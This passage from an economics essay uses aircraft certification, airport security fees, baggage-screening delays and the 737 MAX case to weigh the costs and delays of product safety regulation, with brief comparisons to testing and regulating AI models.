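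The certified package included some extra installation parts, so not all of the $950 gap was due to certification. The rest may not match what approval cost Garmin, and only the makers know how much of the gap was cost and how much was profit. Approval is mostly a fixed cost, which should not affect the most profitable price. But many of Garmin's competitors had no approval, so owners of certified aircraft had fewer products to choose from and Garmin could charge them more.

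In August 2017 the FAA replaced many of its detailed design requirements for small aircraft with broader safety goals, and began to accept technical standards written by industry committees as a way to meet them. An advisory group that helped plan the change had aimed for twice the safety at half the cost.

Costs have not visibly halved. A new Cessna 172, a four-seater designed in the 1950s, still sells for more than $400,000. Makers worldwide delivered about 1,100 piston aircraft in 2017 and about 1,700 in 2023, according to their trade association, but demand for flight training and private travel also grew. The new rules mainly help companies that certify new designs, while most aircraft sold are old designs that already have certificates. There seems to be no independent estimate of the savings. The rule change is therefore weak evidence either way on whether cheaper certification lowers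 prices.

### Paying for airport security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government took over airport security and began charging passengers for it. The fee was initially $2.50 per flight, up to $5 each way. In July 2014 it became $5.60 per one-way trip, according to the Transportation Security Administration's *How will the adjustment be implemented?* The Congressional Budget Office's *Discretionary Spending Option 17* reports that fees on passengers and airlines raised about $2 billion in 2012, less than half of the $5 billion aviation security budget. Taxpayers, including people who never fly, covered the rest.

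Airlines collect the fee from passengers but can change their fares in response, so passengers' total cost may rise by more or less than the fee. *Air Travel Fares and the September 11 Security Charge* (Chuang, 2018) compared tickets sold before and after the 2014 increase and found that each extra dollar of the fee was associated with about $3 more in fares. The rise per dollar was about $5 on routes with one airline, $3 on routes with two and $2 on more competitive routes.

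This pattern fits the earlier example in which competition brings the pass-through rate down towards one. The size of the effect is harder to believe, because it would imply that a $3.10 rise in the fee on a nonstop one-way trip raised the fare by more than $9. The fee on many trips with a change of planes rose by only 60 cents, so the estimate partly depends on comparing different kinds of trip, whose fares may have changed by different amounts for other reasons.

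US air fares in 2011 suggest the opposite. Congress let several ticket taxes, including a 7.5 percent tax on fares, lapse from 23 July to 7 August, according to the MIT Global Airline Industry Program (2012). Nearly all large US airlines raised their fares and kept the difference, as Star-Advertiser's *Airlines snatch ticket tax* (2011) reports, so most passengers paid about the same as before. The government had been collecting about $200 million a week from these taxes.

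Airlines could not add many flights in two weeks. When the number of seats is fixed, the price that fills them depends on what passengers will pay, whether or not the government takes part of it. A developer with no spare chips is in the same position. Airlines also knew that the taxes would probably return, so they had little reason to start a price war.

### Paying in time

Airport security also takes up passengers' time. In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) measured how passengers reacted when airports began screening all checked bags for explosives. Airports started on different dates in 2002, so the economists could compare airports that had begun screening with those that had not.

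Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting their trip at an airport by about 6 percent, and by about 9 percent at the 50 busiest airports. For trips of less than 500 miles from those busy airports, where driving is a realistic alternative, the fall was about 16 percent. Passengers who were only changing planes did not go through screening again, and their numbers did not fall, so it is unlikely that some other problem at the same airports drove people away.

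Baggage screening had no measurable effect on fares. A study of ticket prices would therefore have concluded that it cost passengers nothing.

Blalock and colleagues checked whether a delay could explain such a large fall. They valued an hour of a passenger's time at about $25 and assumed that screening took an extra 30 minutes, worth $12.50, or five times the security fee on a single flight. A typical one-way trip cost $330, including the fare and the value of the travel time, so the delay raised the full cost by 3.8 percent. Earlier research suggested that a 1 percent rise in price reduces air travel by at least 1.6 percent, which gives a fall of about 6 percent. But they had no measurements of the actual delay, and a 15-minute delay would halve the predicted fall.

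Their estimate of the total damage is less convincing. They calculated that screening cost airlines $1.1 billion in the last quarter of 2002 and led to 129 road deaths, because some people drove instead. The calculation applies the 6 percent fall to the whole quarter and the whole country, but in the same study they assumed that screening began only on 1 January 2003 at 33 of the 50 busiest airports. They also could not measure how long the fall lasted, because soon every airport was screening bags and none were left for comparison.

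In a simulation in *An Assessment of the Impacts of Inspection Time*, air travel's share of trips on the routes covered was 32 percent with two-hour inspections and 49 percent with ten-minute ones. But passengers gained little when the inspection time fell from twenty minutes to ten, so short waits may do little harm.

The burden of each check also depends on the system's design, which investment can improve. The large scanners gave a false alarm for almost 30 percent of bags. In most airports, passengers had to carry their bags to a separate screening area, but seven airports had built scanners into the conveyor belts behind the check-in desk, so screening took none of the passengers' time. Anthropic made a similar improvement when it replaced a separate classifier with a probe that uses the model's own computations.

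### The cost of too little scrutiny

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that saving money on safety can be expensive. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and the company had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

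Boeing wanted to spare airlines that bought the 737 MAX the cost of training pilots in a simulator. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020. By January 2020, Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion, including compensation for airlines and higher production costs.

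The two versions of the MAX that Boeing had not yet certified then waited far longer than the earlier ones.

| Version | First flight | FAA certification | Time between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAX 8 | January 2016 | March 2017 | 13 months |
| MAX 9 | April 2017 | February 2018 | 10 months |
| MAX 7 | March 2018 | August 2026 | More than 8 years |
| MAX 10 | June 2021 | October 2026 | More than 5 years |

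The last two approvals were for the Boeing 737 MAX 7 (Gulf News, *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate*) and the MAX 10 (Vasile, 2026, *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*). The MAX 10's first customer, the Canadian airline WestJet, should get its aircraft in 2027 (Werner, 2026, *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*).

Stricter review explains only part of the wait. The pandemic slowed work and reduced demand for aircraft. Boeing also had to deal with an engine anti-ice system that could overheat and damage the engines. It had asked the FAA to exempt the MAX 7 temporarily from the relevant safety rule, but withdrew the request in January 2024, weeks after a panel blew off a MAX 9 in flight. Still, two versions of an existing aircraft seem unlikely to have taken so long without the crashes, which led Congress in 2020 to tighten the FAA's control over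 the company employees who make checks on its behalf.

Both critics and defenders of AI regulation can cite this case, because it shows that a regulator can delay a product for years and that the delay may begin with a company's failure to test properly. Similarly, but on a much smaller scale, safety problems with OpenAI's own models led to its training pauses in 2026.

### Long-lived aircraft and short-lived models

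An aircraft design stays much the same for decades, so its maker can recover the cost of certification slowly. The first 737 flew in 1967, and Boeing still sells newer versions of it. A leading AI developer replaces its best model every ten to twelve weeks. Even in ten weeks, a popular model has enough users to keep the cost of testing per user low. Delay matters far more than cost. If a model had waited as long as the MAX 10 and came out in December 2026, it would date from August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT.

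Aircraft makers also know what they have to prove. A wing, for example, must withstand one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. Engineers know that load from decades of flights and accidents, and any two competent laboratories should agree on whether a wing has passed. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much help an AI model can safely give with a cyberattack, or a test that reliably predicts what a model will do in new situations.

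This makes it riskier to let AI developers check their own work. Boeing's employees at least had to apply the FAA's standards, and dangerous software still got through. Under the three state laws, AI developers also write their own frameworks.

The liability evidence is also hard to apply to AI. Most AI models are not used long enough to accumulate decades of claims, so an 18-year limit on liability would do almost nothing for a developer that retires its models after a year or two. Downloadable models are an exception, because people can keep using copies for as long as they like and the developer cannot recall them. Their developers might one day face suits over models released long ago, as Cessna did over its old aircraft.

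The fall in accidents would probably not carry over to AI either. Pilots became more careful because they themselves would suffer in a crash, but someone who uses a model to attack a hospital does not bear the hospital's losses. Congress made a similar distinction in 1994, when it let people who were not aboard the aircraft keep their right to sue.

The baggage study applies better to AI because its findings depend on how people react to delays and false alarms, not on how long a product lasts. If a programmer's time is worth $60 an hour, spending ten minutes rewriting a blocked request costs $10, more than the $8 Anthropic charges for a million input tokens of Fable 5.2.
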